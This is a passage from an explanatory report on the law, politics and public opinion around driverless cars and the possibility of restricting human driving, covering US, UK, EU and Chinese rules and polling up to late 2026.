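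Juries seldom do this kind of calculation. They usually ask what a reasonable person would have done, and as long as nearly everyone drives, driving will seem reasonable. Common practice isn't a complete defence, though. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand's court held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

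Most people who cause a crash have done something careless, such as looking at a phone, and an injured person can already sue over that. The new claim, that it was unreasonable for a person to be driving at all, would matter when the driver did nothing else wrong. Suppose a child runs out, and a sober driver brakes after a normal 1.5 seconds but still hits her. Today the driver would probably not be liable. To win with the new claim, the child's family would also have to prove that the car's software would have avoided her. They could simulate the crash, as Waymo does with human crashes, but the carmaker would control most of the evidence.

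The law professor Ryan Abbott argued in 2018 that once computers are safer than people, courts should eventually judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done. That would make almost every driver who caused a crash liable for it. It would work much like a charge for driving, except that only drivers unlucky enough to cause a crash would pay it.

No court appears to have decided such a case. Most driverless cars are taxis, so they rarely carry anyone who could choose to drive. Partly automated cars don't raise the question in the same way, because they need a person's attention to be safe. Courts have mostly heard the opposite complaint. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system looked away and killed a young woman.

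### American law in late 2026

The United States still has no national law on the safety of driverless cars. A bill passed the House of Representatives almost unanimously in 2017 but died in the Senate, according to Washington Examiner's *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries* (2026). In January 2026 the Republican Bob Latta and the Democrat Debbie Dingell released a draft of a new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the bill would require federal regulators to write a safety standard very different from any before it. The bill would also limit what states and cities could regulate.

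That limit helped end the partnership. Smart Cities Dive reported that the bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, and that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no. The bill had gone no further by late November, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, has done better. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May (Holland & Knight, 2026). It would set federal safety rules for driverless commercial vehicles and might override some state laws, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026). The committee's chairman put off a vote by the full House until after the August recess (Ogozalek, 2026, in *Graves*). Congress then extended the existing highway law to 11 December without adding general rules for driverless cars.

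In the states, the main fight is over whether self-driving vehicles must carry a human. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by May, labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO had blocked bills favourable to driverless-car companies in at least eight states, including New York and Virginia. A Colorado measure would require a commercial driver's licence holder to ride in and monitor any self-driving commercial vehicle, with fines that start at $1,000 and double (Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026)). Hanson's *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* (2026) reports that two bills to restrict commercial self-driving vehicles advanced in Iowa in February.

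Opponents of the Colorado measure point out that about three dozen states have explicitly allowed driverless lorries to be tested or used. No state had banned them by statute when Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* appeared in March. Laws that require a human monitor also rely on the kind of attention people are worst at.

Cities have less power because many states reserve this area of law for themselves. When New York City let Waymo begin testing in 2025, a trained specialist had to sit at the wheel. Boston councillors have considered a similar rule.

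### Has anyone proposed a ban?

No legislature appears to have considered a bill to end human driving. Several have considered protecting it.

California's Drive My Car Act went furthest. As introduced by Senator Christopher Cabaldon in February 2026, the bill would have stopped insurers from charging people more for choosing to drive a car that could drive itself. Cabaldon wanted to protect drivers from "financial coercion", according to the California Senate Committee on Insurance's *Drive My Car Act* (2026). The state's insurance department said California's rules already prohibited this. Insurers called the danger hypothetical, and no group registered support.

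Cabaldon then removed the insurance rules. The version described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *Drive My Car Act* (2026) would only have required carmakers to tell insurers about software updates, and the Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 (We Vote Project's *Drive My Car Act*). In June the Assembly amended it into something closer to a right to drive. Carmakers would have had to let drivers switch off automated systems wherever they could previously drive by hand, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

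The bill's preamble says the technology "may ultimately prove to be safer than human driving" in most or all circumstances, but it still calls personal autonomy at the wheel a fundamental value. The bill's supporters were therefore prepared to protect the choice to drive even if the safety argument for a ban was right. On 30 August, a day before the deadline for passing bills, the Assembly moved the bill to the inactive file, which normally means a bill will not pass that session (GovBuddy's *SB 1315* (2026)).

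California law gives drivers some protection, because a company that wants to put a self-driving car on the road must certify that its operator can take control, for instance with the brake or steering wheel. A law against overriding capable cars, one of the narrower bans, would have to change that requirement. Lawmakers were moving the other way in 2026, when they sent the governor a bill on driverless fleets. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the senator's office, reports that the bill would, among other things, ensure that people could disable the cars manually or remotely.

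Elsewhere, lawmakers have protected human driving in passing. An Arizona bill, in one of the states friendliest to driverless cars, states that it doesn't restrict licensed people from driving a fully autonomous vehicle that has controls (Arizona Legislature's *autonomous vehicles*). Other states' bills have similar clauses.

### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires driverless cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act doesn't require anyone to use the cars.

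Its practical effects are only beginning. In October 2026 Waymo, Wayve and Baidu were testing in London, and Wayve had started carrying passengers with a safety driver. The GMB union asked the government to slow down to protect taxi drivers, and the team around Labour's Andy Burnham was reportedly more sceptical than Keir Starmer's team had been (O'Malley, 2026, *Driverless cars are a progressive cause*).

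The European Union adopted common technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles in 2022, at first for small production runs, but each country decides where the cars may drive. Many European countries belong to the 1968 Vienna Convention, a treaty that requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Its members amended it in 2022 so that an automated system can meet that requirement under national law. These changes allow automated driving without restricting human driving.

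Much of the detail in China's rules on self-driving cars has come from cities, such as Shenzhen in 2022 and Beijing in 2025, so the Washington Examiner article overstates the case when it says China passed a national law years ago. Chinese cities are also used to banning vehicles. Guangzhou banned motorcycles from its urban districts in 2007, partly because of crashes. A city government like that could probably close its centre to human drivers with less opposition than an American one would face.

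### What people tell pollsters

Majorities in several polls distrust driverless cars. The table gives results from Pew Research Center (2026), YouGov (2026) in Britain, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) in the United States, and the Greater London Authority. The remaining respondents were unsure or neutral, or saw no difference.

| Who and when | Question | For driverless cars | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
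| Pew Research Center, US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How comfortable would you be riding in one? | 23% at least somewhat | 71% not too or not at all |
| YouGov, 5,168 British adults, 29 January 2026 | Should fully driverless cars be allowed on British roads? | 20% | 62% |
| YouGov, 1,112 US adult citizens, 1–5 May 2026 | Which is safer to ride in now, a car driven by an average person or a driverless car? | 7% | 65% |
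| Same poll | Which is safer to ride in now, a car driven by you or a driverless car? | 8% | 72% |
| Same poll | Which will be safer in 50 years, a car driven by an average person or a driverless car? | 30% | 34% |
| Same poll | Would you support or oppose driverless taxis in your city or town? | 31% | 51% |
| Greater London Authority, over 1,000 Londoners, June 2026 | Do you support or oppose driverless taxis in London? | 29% | 42% |

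None of these questions is about losing the choice to drive. The closest is from an old survey of 1,000 British motorists for IAM RoadSmart, a charity that trains advanced drivers, in which 65% thought a human being should always be in control of the vehicle, according to ITS International. But someone could hold that view because they distrust the machines, and change their mind if they came to trust them.

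Opinion may change as more people ride in driverless cars, which only about 5% of Americans have done. Gallup found in April 2026 that riders were more likely than other people to think the cars safe, though this may be because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them. Gallup also found that Americans' confidence in the cars' safety had fallen since 2018, even as more of them expected the cars to become common.

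Age may matter more. In YouGov's May poll, 47% of Americans under 30 were enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, compared with 16% of those aged 65 or over. If younger people keep their views as they age, a ban will be less unpopular in thirty years than it is now. Half of all respondents also expected driverless cars to make people worse at driving, a more confident view than the evidence justifies.

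### Better than average

Most drivers think they drive better than most other drivers. In 1981 the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked 161 students in the United States and Sweden to rank themselves against the others in their group. For skill, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the top half.

Such claims can be true, since nine of the ten drivers in the earlier example were safer than average. That can't explain Svenson's result, because only half of a group can be in its top half. People may judge good driving differently, with cautious drivers valuing caution and fast ones valuing reflexes. They also get little feedback. At the accident rate Templeton gives, an average driver goes about 18 years between accidents, which is long enough to come to feel skilful.

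The neurosurgeon Slotkin thinks driverless cars are spreading slowly because people compare them with the excellent drivers they imagine themselves to be. As a result, people won't accept a driverless car until it is far better than real drivers.

In YouGov's May poll, 72% of respondents thought they were safer than a driverless car, and 65% thought an average person was. Since most people trust even an average driver more than a machine, overconfidence in their own driving seems to explain only a small part of the distrust. Most Americans apparently don't know about driverless cars' crash record or don't believe it, and telling drivers that they are worse than they think would not change that.

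Studies disagree on how safe people want driverless cars to be. In a Chinese survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people would tolerate driverless cars that were four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's injury rate, 5.6 times lower than the human benchmark, would already meet that standard. Azim Shariff and colleagues (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people and found much higher demands, which they attributed to people's belief that they drive better than average and a general dislike of relying on algorithms. Both biases were hard to change.

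A higher standard for machines isn't necessarily irrational. People accept more danger from things they control, and one software fault can affect thousands of cars at once. But control can't be the whole explanation, because people also trusted human drivers more when they controlled neither car. When YouGov asked which car would be safer to meet at a crossing as a pedestrian, 61% chose one driven by an average person and 11% chose a self-driving car.

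### Slotkin and the defenders of driving

Slotkin's main example is the San Francisco power failure of December 2025. News reports covered the stranded Waymos, although the fleet had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that night without a crash or an injury. Slotkin adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and that these deaths aren't treated as news.

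The contrast is striking, but it compares very different amounts of driving. The 2025 estimate works out at about 100 deaths a day, not 115, and Americans drive about nine billion miles a day. Waymo was covering about two million miles a week that autumn. At that weekly mileage, people would cause roughly one death every ten months, so a night without a death is almost no evidence for Slotkin's point. The injury record is much better evidence.

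Slotkin's answer draws on medicine, where 30 years of work have shown that making patients safer and making them feel safe are separate tasks. This argument for winning people's trust doesn't depend on forcing them to stop driving.

Alex Roy, a writer and rally driver, is one of the best-known defenders of driving. He started the Human Driving Association in 2018 after reading a set of principles in which Robin Chase, a founder of the car-sharing company Zipcar, imagined dense cities full of shared driverless fleets. Roy wrote a manifesto in 90 minutes, and by 2019 the group had 10,000 members, according to UnHerd (2019).

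*Fighting for the Right to Drive in an Autonomous Future* (Brasuell, 2019) reports that the association wants every vehicle to have a steering wheel. That rule would protect people who want to drive, but it would also restrict people who want to be driven, because it would outlaw Zoox's driverless taxi, which has no steering wheel.

The association also wants a constitutional amendment creating a right to drive, which suggests that it doesn't expect the existing constitution to protect drivers. An amendment normally needs approval from 38 states and two thirds of each house of Congress, and the states last ratified one in 1992. The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto* would let safety technologies limit the right if they don't infringe on freedom of movement. That would allow a car that lets a person steer and steps in only to prevent a crash.

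The journalist Kevin Roose proposed a national ban on driving that would begin in 2017 and be complete by 2020. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, replied in *No, Politicians Shouldn’t Outlaw Driving to Usher in Self-Driving Cars* that the average American car was more than 11 years old, and that the median estimate of specialists surveyed in 2014 was that consumers would be able to get fully self-driving cars in 2030. The institute was right to doubt Roose's timetable, since consumers still can't buy such a car in 2026.

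The institute supports driverless cars and, like Slotkin, wants the public to accept them. Its more lasting objection is that threatening to ban driving makes people harder to persuade, which could delay the switch and lead to more deaths. Nobody has tested this directly, but the Drive My Car Act shows that lawmakers can worry about pressure on drivers even when no legislature has proposed a ban.
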